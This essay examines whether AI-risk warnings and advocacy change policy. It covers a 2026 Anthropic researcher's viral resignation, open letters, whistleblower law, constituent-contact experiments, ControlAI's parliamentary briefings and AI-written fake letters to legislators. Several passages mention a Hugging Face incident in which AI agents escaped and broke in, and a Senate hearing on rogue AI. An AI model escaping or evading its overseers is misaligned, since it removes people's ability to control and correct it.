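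On July 28 employees of the leading American labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders. Signing was safer than resigning, since no company can easily punish hundreds of staff at once, but it was also less dramatic, and readers could reasonably wonder how worried the signatories were if they all kept working at the labs.

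The letter may have had more effect inside the companies. An employee who publicly agreed with a colleague's warning in September was repeating something the company's founders had signed in July. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page investigation of the incident in late August, so by the time Coxon resigned, reporters could check the story he referred to.

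### Coxon's resignation, day by day

On Tuesday, September 8, the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon at 7:46 pm Eastern time, and his seven posts followed at 8:04. *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a translation in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reproduces the argument. Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives softened this in public to sound sensible. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed the danger, while those at Anthropic understood it but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He was hopeful about agreements between American labs to slow down, which he said the Hugging Face attack had made more feasible. He thought preventing a global race might take greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

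Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. According to Fortune (2026), he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent systems under control. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior people tended to be more concerned. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg lists Benton as a current Anthropic employee, but he had left for METR in late August, so he risked less by agreeing.

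These replies probably mattered a great deal, because without them Anthropic could have treated Coxon as a junior employee who had misunderstood his colleagues. There was also a flood of messages inside the company, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026).

**Wednesday, September 9.** The thread passed 115 million views. IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* collects the replies from Congress. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called it "highly concerning" on the television show *The View*. Bernie Sanders said Americans wanted to ban superintelligence. Lieu called the thread "exhibit number 739" for passing his Kill Switch bill, and Trahan said it was time for Congress to "get off the sidelines".

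Cruz's answer shows that a warning on its own can have little effect. He recalled Elon Musk telling him on his podcast in 2025 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of destroying humanity. That year, Cruz led the Senate push for the moratorium on state AI laws.

By the end of Thursday, September 10, Coxon had given interviews to Fox News, CBS, MSNBC and Wired, among others. Some journalists were disappointed. A writer at Fortune (2026), whose friends had started asking about the apocalypse, complained that Coxon's thread was vague and gave regulators no specific examples to act on. Coxon had told Axios on Wednesday that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but was worried about what competition would make it do later. As Gizmodo noted, he acknowledged that he wasn't revealing any secrets.

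On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Within hours, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the call for coordination. Jensen Huang praised Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, according to the Hindustan Times article *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. President Trump's "hoax" post came two days later.

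### What the resignation changed

The strongest evidence that Coxon had an effect is on public attention. In David Shor's polling, attention rose as much that week as it had over the whole previous year, which included the Hugging Face incident, the July letter and the turn against data centres. Amodei's essay also came out that week, and nobody can separate its effect from Coxon's. But Amodei was partly responding to Coxon, so some of the essay's effect is also due to Coxon.

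Coxon's resignation might not have worked without the incident. The closest comparison is Sharma, who resigned from the same company in February, before the agents escaped, with a similar warning that the public mostly ignored. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes Coxon's resignation as a fairly ordinary one that landed in a "powder keg". The incident seems to have made the danger believable, and Coxon then gave people a person and a simple story to talk about.

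Lichtenberg adds a less flattering explanation, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. This can happen as easily to true claims as to false ones, so the size of the reaction doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

Legislators also became more interested. Nate Soares, a researcher who has warned about extinction for years, used to struggle to get meetings. Mowshowitz reports that during a meeting planned with one representative that month, about six representatives came through the room, asking questions such as how much time was left.

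It is harder to find a bill that Coxon changed. Lieu and Trahan both used the thread to promote bills they had already introduced. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern, in which advocates keep solutions ready, sometimes for years, and attach them to whatever problem suddenly gets attention. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the thread with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the debate onto the same legislation. But Cruz and Sanders, the two who had drawn the most attention, were working on separate proposals, and Hawley and Blumenthal had crossed party lines a year earlier.

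By early December Congress had passed none of these bills. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it would no longer override stronger state laws, but safety groups had been running advertisements against the earlier draft, and Democrats had just won both chambers. Those are better explanations for the revision than a thread that never mentioned state laws.

In the Senate, the break-in may have been more useful than Coxon's resignation. At a subcommittee hearing on rogue AI that autumn, Hawley showed a slide about Hugging Face. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who supports regulation as saying that the senators all knew details of the incident and wanted tougher liability rules. A break-in gives a committee facts to investigate and a company to question, whereas Coxon had mostly offered his own and his colleagues' opinions.

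### Was it coordinated?

Critics of the safety movement soon argued that the whole week was planned. In 2025, David Sacks had blamed effective altruist "propaganda money" for Americans' fear of AI (Fortune, 2025), and he now applied the same theory to Coxon.

Much of the evidence concerns timing. The Wall Street Journal's story appeared 18 minutes before the thread, so Coxon must have spoken to the paper in advance. His account was less than a week old. Three policy advocates shared the thread within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project. *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter article by amuse on X that sets out Sacks's case, points out that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, supports some of these groups through his fund.

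Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. That would explain why advocates were ready to share a post from an account with no followers. But when Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, Coxon answered, "Not at all." The news site Pirate Wires then reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had helped arrange his interviews. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports that Pirate Wires relied on two unnamed people and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on September 9.

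If the report is right, Coxon's denial was misleading. He may have thought Baier was asking about the decision to resign, but viewers would have concluded that he'd had no professional help. Hiring the firm doesn't prove that someone belongs to one camp, since its clients have included both Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people predicting extinction, and Timnit Gebru, who thinks such predictions distract from present harms.

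An advance interview and a firm to handle bookings show that people planned the launch. They don't show that anyone told Coxon to resign or wrote his argument, and amuse on X concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. The advocates' quick response also doesn't show that they caused the public response. They probably brought the thread its first readers, since the account had no followers. But many of the same advocates and funders were active in February, when Sharma's letter got about a million views.

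The variety of people who joined in is evidence that the reaction to the thread wasn't manufactured. The Stanford Review counts 27 members of Congress who reposted it, and Tallinn's grants don't explain why Cruz was talking about it on daytime television. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, makes a weaker argument, that no artificial campaign could produce 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the industry would have a better image. But fear spreads more easily than reassurance, so a campaign that failed for an industry message might still work for a frightening one.

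### Books, scenarios and newsletters

Writers usually reach fewer people than Coxon did, but sometimes one of their readers is a decision maker. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that building superhuman AI with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Mowshowitz reports that the book convinced Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and so prepared him to respond to the events of 2026. In September Casar and Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

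The steps from book to reader to bill are unusually clear, but Sanders was working on AI legislation anyway, and Casar, a leading House progressive, was an obvious partner. The book may have helped by getting Casar to think about extinction before most of his House colleagues had moved past their first questions.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of its two endings, kill humanity. The next month Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Asked whether the government might have to pause development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The scenario is about an American company racing a Chinese one, so a reader could take it as a reason to slow down or as a reason to win. That July the administration released its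 AI Action Plan to speed up development. Kokotajlo had reached the vice president without any visible effect on policy, though he did become a witness at the Senate's hearing on rogue AI.

Dean Ball, a newsletter writer, became the main staff author of the Action Plan. His newsletter on AI policy, *Hyperdimensional*, was sceptical of heavy regulation, and in April 2025 the White House made him a senior policy adviser. Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with AI researchers, said that anyone familiar with AI policy would already know him. He left soon after the plan's publication.

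A newsletter lets officials see how someone thinks before they hire them. But Ball had also worked at think tanks, and the administration presumably chose him partly because he already agreed with much of its programme. Strictly speaking, his influence is the difference between the plan he drafted and the one another suitable candidate would have written, which nobody can observe.

These examples make writing look more powerful than it usually is, because people rarely tell stories about books that didn't influence politicians. The same is true of resignations. At least four people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026. One of them, Zoë Hitzig, explained in The New York Times that she was leaving OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT. After Coxon, Robert O'Callahan quit Google because his team's new chips would make AI progress even faster. Neither Hitzig's nor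 O'Callahan's resignation had nearly as much effect as Coxon's.

### Does evidence change what officials do?

Experiments avoid this bias towards success stories because researchers count the failures too. In the largest, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini worked with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities.

In one experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy studies, valued large studies more than small ones, and changed their beliefs after seeing the results. In another, researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. More than a year later, those mayors' municipalities were about 10 percentage points more likely to be sending such letters.

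This is a clear case of influence, but close to the easiest possible. The letters are cheap, they bring in money, a mayor can order them without a vote, and no industry spends millions to stop them. A senator considering licences for advanced AI has none of these advantages, and the evidence about the danger is much more disputed.

In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), Max Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to a programme that connected them with researchers on child and family policy or to a comparison group. The researchers were trained to work with Congress and answered the offices' questions. Offices in the programme later placed more value on research for understanding issues, and the bills they introduced contained more language about research evidence.

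The study shows influence on drafting, not on law, because a bill that cites more research isn't necessarily better or more likely to pass. It still suggests that an unknown researcher can affect a bill by answering an office's questions over several months. Coxon's thread reached far more people, but no one has identified a clause it changed.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and legal protection

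A much less famous warning in 2024 had clearer results, probably because its demands were specific. That May, the news site Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI soon dropped the threat and released former staff from the promise.

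In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop banning criticism, set up anonymous ways to report dangers to boards and regulators, support a culture of open criticism, and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them came from acts that were not yet illegal.

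Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI about its agreements that August and introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with senators from both parties in May 2025. California included whistleblower protections in its frontier AI law the same year. Its vetoed 2024 safety bill would also have protected whistleblowers, so the letter wasn't the only source of these ideas. But the demands, the people who made them and the later legal texts match well enough that the letter probably had some influence.

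The California law, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with power to act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send the employee monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

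The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so he probably wouldn't have qualified. The law also doesn't protect posts on X or interviews with newspapers. Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower", saying he only repeated in public what researchers say in private.

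Congress has still not passed a law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Federal rules protect people who report securities fraud and bar companies from using contracts to stop employees from going to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but they offer little help to someone who thinks a lawful training run is dangerous. Grassley's bill would cover reports of substantial dangers to public safety even when no law has been broken, and would let employees who suffer retaliation seek their jobs back and double their lost pay. The researcher Alex Turner asked Congress for such protections in a statement for the Senate's rogue AI hearing.

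Better laws would not remove all the pressure to stay silent. Mowshowitz says that current lab employees mostly stay quiet because of workplace culture, and sometimes because they lack permission to speak, especially at Anthropic. The public replies from Hubinger and Marks show that Anthropic's staff can speak at least sometimes. But both were supporting a colleague who had already left, and neither gave up any shares to do it.

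## Writing to, calling and meeting representatives

People can warn their representatives about AI without giving up a job or shares, but few contact them about any subject. In a survey of 1,001 American adults in late summer 2025, 22% said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. People tend to exaggerate their civic activity, so Neblo estimates that the true figure is about one in seven (*The Future of Constituent Engagement*, testimony to a House committee, 2025). People with college degrees are more likely to make contact, and most people who make contact use email, online petitions and other easy digital channels.

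### What happens to a message

When a constituent emails a representative in support of a bill on AI testing, a junior aide or an intern usually opens the message and checks the address, because most offices want to hear only from their own district. The aide enters the email in a database and labels it by topic and by whether the sender supports the bill. Phone calls and paper letters go into the same database. The constituent later gets a reply, often a standard letter on the topic, which AI may have helped to draft. Ward (2025), a House official, said in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, testimony to the same hearing, that offices already use AI to draft replies but still analyse trends in their mail by hand.

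The representative will probably never read the email. Before a vote or a speech, senior staff search the database to see how many constituents have written on each side, and they tell the representative the totals. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021), which draws on interviews with 18 senior congressional aides and a survey of 101, describes how one office did this in 2017, when Republicans were trying to repeal President Obama's health care law. Staff sorted the messages into three groups: people who wanted to keep the law, people who thought the repeal didn't go far enough, and people who supported the repeal bill. If staff had counted only "for" and "against", they would have combined the first two groups, who opposed the bill for opposite reasons. An office could easily make that mistake with an AI bill that some people think is too strict and others think is too weak.

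A message that mentions no bill is harder for a representative's office to use. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, offered a form letter that expressed concern about extinction but named no legislation, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on an effective altruist forum. An office could count such letters as a sign that voters care about AI, but not as support for a particular bill. The letters might still affect which issues the office works on, and *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* argues that this is where the public has most of its influence.

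Letters about policy also compete with requests from constituents who need help with a late benefit payment or a visa. Roll Call (2026) reported in August that the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit led by former congressional staff, had found that this casework was nearing a "boiling point".

Constituents send almost nothing about most bills, so staff phone interest groups and experts to ask what they think. As one legislative director put it, "we want to hear from somebody". A researcher whose number an aide already has may therefore have more effect on an obscure AI bill than the public does, without asking for a meeting.

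### Form letters, personal letters, calls and visits

The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, has for years asked their staff which kinds of contact would influence a member who hadn't decided how to vote. Slides from NADO (2014), an association of regional development organisations, list the staff's ratings.

| Kind of contact | Staff who said it would have "some" or "a lot" of influence |
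|---|---|
| Visit from a constituent | 97% |
| Personal letter | 90% |
| Personal email | 88% |
| Phone call | 86% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 82% |
| Form email | 51% |
| Comment on social media | 42% |

Almost everything looks influential on this measure because "some" influence could mean very little. The share of staff who answer "a lot" varies more. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Congressional Staff Believe Constituents Are More Influential Than Lobbyists* reports that in one of the foundation's surveys, 46% of staff said a constituent's visit has "a lot" of influence, while 8% said the same of a lobbyist's visit.

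Constituents also find it easier to get a meeting. A House scheduler quoted in Roll Call's *Report Outlines Constituent Meeting Do's and Don'ts* (2014) said that requests from constituents take priority over all others, though constituents who are known to be donors tend to see more senior people. The usual weakness of these meetings is poor preparation. According to the Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), 91% of staff wanted to know how a bill would affect their district or state, but only 9% often received such information. A nurse who can describe what happened when a local hospital started using an AI system can provide local information that a national campaign's letter lacks.

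*Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* reports an experiment in which senior aides imagined that their office had received letters about a bill. The researchers randomly varied the number of letters (2, 20 or 200) and whether the wording was similar or different. Aides then rated, on a four-point scale, how much weight the letters would have in their advice to the member. Going from 2 letters to 20 raised the rating by 0.55 points, but going from 20 to 200 raised it by only 0.15, which could easily be chance. Similar wording lowered the rating by 0.46 points, almost as much as going from 2 letters to 20 raised it. In the interviews, one chief of staff recalled replying to a constituent who didn't remember writing, apparently because they had only added their name to a form email.

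All of this evidence depends on what staff say they would do. They have reasons to overstate constituents' influence, since an aide who said lobbyists matter more than voters would be admitting to something most people think is wrong. A society of association executives, whose members organise this kind of advocacy, also sponsored the foundation's 2017 report. And the questions are about an undecided member, while on many votes the party's position decides how members vote before any mail arrives. Votes are better evidence because members cast them in public and have to defend them later. If contact changes votes, legislators who receive it should vote differently from similar legislators who don't.

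### Three field experiments

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University tested whether emails affect legislators' votes, working with a coalition that was campaigning for a state bill in New Hampshire. The coalition's supporters emailed a randomly chosen group of legislators. Those legislators got about three emails each and were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than the others. In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Bergan called the effect substantial and suggested that phone calls might work even better.

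A New Hampshire representative has only about 3,000 constituents, so three emails is about one for every thousand people. At that rate, a congressional district of around 760,000 people would send about 760. The experiment also covered only one bill in one state, and small experiments that find large effects often overstate them.

Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, tested whether constituents' phone calls affected legislators' votes in Michigan, where a health group wanted a law requiring every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned people in randomly chosen legislators' districts, described the bill, and immediately connected those who agreed to support it to their legislator's office. The firm aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator over two weeks, while a comparison group of legislators received none. Legislators assigned calls were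 about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

The experiment detected no difference between the effects of 22 calls and 65. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that state legislators hear from voters so rarely on most issues that a handful of calls is enough. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference.

Many of the callers had probably never thought about the bill until the firm phoned and gave them one side of it, but the legislators seem to have treated the calls as a sign of what their districts wanted. This makes the result less encouraging, since any organisation with enough money can hire a firm to do the same for its own bill. Bergan expects calls to have smaller effects on well-known or partisan issues. Some Republicans opposed the Michigan bill, but neither party had a firm position on it and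 there was little competing publicity.

*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) tested whether giving legislators survey data on their constituents' views changes how they vote. In 2008, New Mexico's governor called a special summer session to consider new spending. The researchers surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the other half to vote the way their constituents wanted.

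This suggests that some legislators who vote against local opinion have misjudged it, which fits the surveys of politicians described earlier. Offices rarely poll their voters on policy, mostly because it costs too much. A group that wants AI rules could therefore pay for district polls, but some legislators might learn that their voters disagree with the group. The New Mexico proposals were new, so legislators had little other evidence of local opinion. A senator who already knows that most voters want AI regulated might learn less from a poll.

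In the New Mexico experiment, legislators could have passed the polling results to colleagues in the comparison group, which would have hidden some of the effect. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, found signs of this and estimated that the true effect was about twice as large. Two years later, Coppock discovered a coding error that had treated all the legislators as equally close in ideology. The corrected analysis did not provide enough evidence to show any spillover, so the larger estimate no longer stands.

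### When contact didn't work

Later experiments have been less encouraging for people who aren't constituents. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes an experiment by Yan in which phone calls from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

Camp and colleagues then ran four experiments of their own with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In the first, a disabled veteran who was well known in a southern state's capitol briefed legislators in person on bills to help veterans. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. They were no more likely to add their names to the bills than legislators whom nobody had briefed. A member of the legislature's staff gave the same information to other randomly chosen legislators, and their support rose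 by about 4 points after adjusting for differences between the bills. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators research or economic forecasts, again with no detectable effect on the legislators' public support.

The legislators apparently trusted the staff member more than the veteran, even though both had the same facts. But the bills were already written and moving through the legislature, and a briefing might have done more during drafting. An advocate might also change things other than public support for a bill.

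The experiments are reasonably consistent with the idea that legislators want to know what their voters think but are wary of outsiders who want something. That would favor an ordinary person who writes to their representative about AI over a campaigner who asks for meetings in districts where they don't live. With so few experiments, though, the difference in results could also come from the particular bills and people involved.

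### When 2.4 votes matter

How much a 12-point effect matters depends on how close the vote is. Suppose 20 members are undecided about a bill and each has an even chance of voting for it. If calls raise that chance to 62%, the expected number of yes votes rises from 10 to 12.4. The table shows how this would change the bill's chance of passing, and does the same for a 3-point effect, which might be more realistic in Congress.

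| Votes the bill needs from the 20 | No calls | 3-point effect | 12-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98% | 99% | over 99% |
| 11 | 41% | 52% | 81% |
| 15 | 2% | 4% | 17% |

The calls could nearly double the bill's chances if it needs 11 of the 20, but if it needs only 6, it will almost certainly pass without them. This calculation assumes that members decide independently, though a party leader might move ten of them at once. It also assumes that opponents don't organise their own calls.

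In 2006, New Hampshire's legislature held both kinds of vote on a bill to ban smoking in restaurants and bars. The House passed it by 189 votes to 156, and the Senate then defeated it by one vote, according to The Dartmouth's *N.H. smoking ban fails by single vote* (2006). Opponents would have needed to win over 17 members to change the House result, while supporters needed to win over only one senator. In the US Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws, a gain of 2.4 votes for either side would not have changed the result.

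*Writing Your Representatives* uses the two Bergan experiments to estimate how many messages it takes, on average, to change the outcome of a vote. The median estimates are 17,000 messages for Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million for Congress. Sending that many personal letters would cost about $440,000 for Michigan and $58 million for Congress, counting the value of the writers' time. A campaign of 19,000 messages would have about a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress.

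These figures could be wrong by a lot. The model treats each message in a normal-sized campaign as equally useful, but the Michigan experiment found no extra effect beyond about 22 calls. The model extends the Michigan result to Congress mainly by scaling up for population and then doubling the result, because nobody has run a similar experiment on congressional votes. Still, a message probably does have more effect in a state legislature than in Congress, where each member was getting 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013 and very likely gets more now.

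For the same reason, a message about an obscure bill should have more influence than one about a famous bill. Ten letters about a state bill on AI in hiring may be all the mail a legislator gets on the subject. In the experiment on congressional aides, each letter between the 2nd and the 20th added roughly 37 times as much weight as each letter between the 20th and the 200th, and the later letters may have added nothing.

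While a bill is still in draft, a constituent needs to persuade only its sponsor or an aide to change a clause. Once it reaches the floor, the text is mostly fixed and a majority has to agree to any change. Local legislators also have fewer constituents, so each message competes with fewer others. But most early bills die and most obscure ones matter little, so a letter with a good chance of changing a clause may improve a bill that never becomes law. A message about a famous federal bill has only a tiny chance of changing it, but the bill is much more important.

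### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI organises letters from the public, but most of its known results come from meetings. In September 2024 its staff began contacting British parliamentarians, most of whom they didn't know. They offered each one a briefing on the risk that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and asked them to sign a public statement. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that 126 of the first 140 briefings were with parliamentarians and 14 were with staff alone. By comparison, the Center for AI Policy's 400 meetings in Washington were with congressional staff.

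By May 5, 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed after more than 160 meetings, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an outside assessment. Of the signatories, 93 sat in the House of Commons or the House of Lords and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. That is about three signatures for every four meetings, a high rate for a small group. But parliamentarians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more worried about it than those who ignore the invitation. The 93 are also only 6% or 7% of the two houses' members.

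According to the assessment, the group's emails achieved much less. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to lawmakers and journalists, which brought in an estimated five to ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. Some of the emails may have made parliamentarians more willing to accept a later meeting, but most of the signatures came either before the emailing grew in the second half of 2025 or through the briefings themselves.

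ControlAI (2026) credits its work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where its own staff testified. One of its British supporters also proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security. This is the best evidence of influence, because it put the campaign's main demand into legislative text. However, it shows influence only over the agenda, and any parliamentarian can propose an amendment. In December 2025, after more than 100 UK lawmakers had backed a call for AI regulation, a government spokesperson told The Epoch Times that the government's position had not changed (*More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*). In July 2026 Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, was still leading ControlAI's push for formal recognition of the threat (Ahmed, 2026,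 *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

In the United States, ControlAI had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026. It reports having briefed more than 100 members and staff since mid-2025, a figure that measures access. Some of those members may have become more worried about AI that summer, but the Hugging Face incident and Jacob Coxon's resignation also made members whom ControlAI had never met more worried.

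Separating these causes requires a comparison group. The outside assessment compares ControlAI with other British campaigns that collected parliamentarians' signatures, which helps show whether 125 is a lot, but not what the signatories would have done without a briefing. ControlAI could find out by choosing at random which new legislators to invite, then comparing how many sign in the invited and uninvited groups. It would need to count everyone it invited, including those who refused, because legislators who accept a briefing are likely to be more interested in the issue already.

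Meeting legislators may not change which bills they support. In Camp and colleagues' experiment, a veteran got into 92% of the offices he tried and gave his briefings face to face, but had no measurable effect on legislators' support for bills. ControlAI may do better because it raises a problem many legislators haven't considered, whereas everyone already knew that veterans deserved help. It also asks for a signature at the meeting or soon afterwards, which is easier to give than a vote.

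### What practitioners recommend

ControlAI asks legislators for a public signature rather than private sympathy because its staff think each signature mainly influences other legislators. In their view, a legislator who privately worries about superintelligence may say nothing for fear of looking foolish, but speaking up is safer once dozens of colleagues have signed. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who usually brought a colleague to the meetings, emphasises being clear and honest about the danger.

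PauseAI UK, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, tried to help MPs who were already interested. In October 2025 it showed a documentary in Parliament about California's vetoed 2024 AI safety bill. In December it proposed and helped organise a debate on AI safety, sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. The group's organisers say this left them well placed to work with the same MPs on amendments to the cybersecurity bill. Drafted speeches are better evidence of influence than a count of meetings, because anyone with the drafts could check them against the official record. But this kind of debate only lets MPs question a minister, not vote on a law.

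In surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, 79% of congressional staff said advocacy groups should get to know the aide who handles their issue, and 62% recommended getting to know the director of the member's local office. The foundation also gave food bank volunteers 40 hours of training before they met their members of Congress. Of the staff they met, 97% agreed that the volunteers were "very prepared", compared with the 12% of staff who say this of a typical constituent. Good preparation probably helps, but the foundation was judging its own training, and the figures don't measure whether any member acted differently.

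Like the stories about influential books and resignations, these accounts mostly leave out the failures.

### Letters that nobody wrote

Staff pay attention to a personal letter partly because writing one takes effort. If 50 people each spent half an hour on a letter, they probably care about the subject and may vote on it. Software can write 50 different letters in a minute, so a personal letter no longer shows that the sender made an effort. Staff also spot organised campaigns mainly by checking whether the messages look alike, and these letters don't.

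In *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators' offices treat machine-written emails differently from those written by people. In 2020 they sent more than 32,000 emails on subjects such as gun control and taxes to about 7,100 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the others. Offices replied to about 17% of the students' emails and 15% of GPT-3's. If staff had recognised and ignored most of the machine-written emails, the gap would have been much larger.

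A reply is a weak measure of influence, since an office may send a standard letter to someone whose opinion it never counts. But GPT-3 wrote poorly by the standards of 2026, and some of its emails had obvious flaws, so offices would probably find it harder now to tell AI-written emails from human ones.

People were faking public opinion before language models made it easy. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about internet regulation in 2017 were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced some of those comments, along with more than half a million fake letters to Congress. The firms that ran the campaign used real people's names without their permission.

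In a more recent case, the board of Southern California's air quality agency narrowly rejected rules to phase out gas heaters in June 2025, after receiving more than 20,000 emails against them. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that the opponents had used CiviClick, an advocacy platform that advertises its use of AI. When the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, some said they had written nothing. Gas companies and many residents did oppose the rules, so the board might have rejected them even without the emails. But its members could not quickly tell how many of the emails came from people who opposed the rules.

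Congress has the same problem. Ward told the House in December 2025 that advocacy campaigns were already using generative AI to target its offices. Staff can check a name and address against the voter file, but the 2017 letters would have passed that test because the people named in them existed. Phoning a few senders works better, but offices don't have the time. AI tools could help staff sort their mail, though a tool that groups similar letters will miss a campaign that makes every letter different.

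The easiest defence against fake messages is to give all written messages less weight. That would hurt honest writers as much as fake ones, and it would suit anyone who doesn't want an office to hear from its voters. Staff would rely more on visits, public meetings and people they already know, which favours constituents with free time and money to travel. A retired engineer can more easily spend a day in Washington talking about AI than a warehouse worker on an hourly wage can.

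Some congressional offices have tried inviting constituents to discuss an issue instead of waiting for them to write. Neblo and colleagues have spent nearly two decades testing online town halls where ordinary constituents discuss one issue with their member of Congress. People who rarely contact Congress took part, and 94% of participants said such meetings were very valuable for democracy and that they would attend another. These responses don't show how members later voted, but an office that chooses whom to invite at least knows that the participants are real constituents.

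## Public comments, testimony and local votes

The law usually requires federal agencies to invite comments on new rules and respond to the serious ones, whereas a congressional office can legally ignore a constituent's letter. In 2023 agencies finalised more than 3,000 rules, while Congress enacted only about 30 laws, according to *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024).

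### What an agency must answer

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the usual steps for making a federal rule. An agency publishes a draft in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone can comment, usually for a month or two. The agency then revises the draft if it sees reason to, and publishes the final rule with a preamble explaining its choices. It can skip the comments if it has good cause. GAO, Congress's audit office, gives natural disasters and public health emergencies as examples.

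An agency must explain how it resolved any significant problems that commenters raised, but it doesn't have to answer every comment, according to USLegal's *Response to Comment*. If it ignores a significant problem, a company or group that the rule affects can ask a court to throw the rule out. Suppose an agency proposes that banks test their AI lending software once a year. One commenter shows that the test would miss discrimination against people with short credit histories, and 10,000 others write that AI is dangerous. The agency has to address the first commenter's point in detail, but it can answer the other 10,000 in a sentence.

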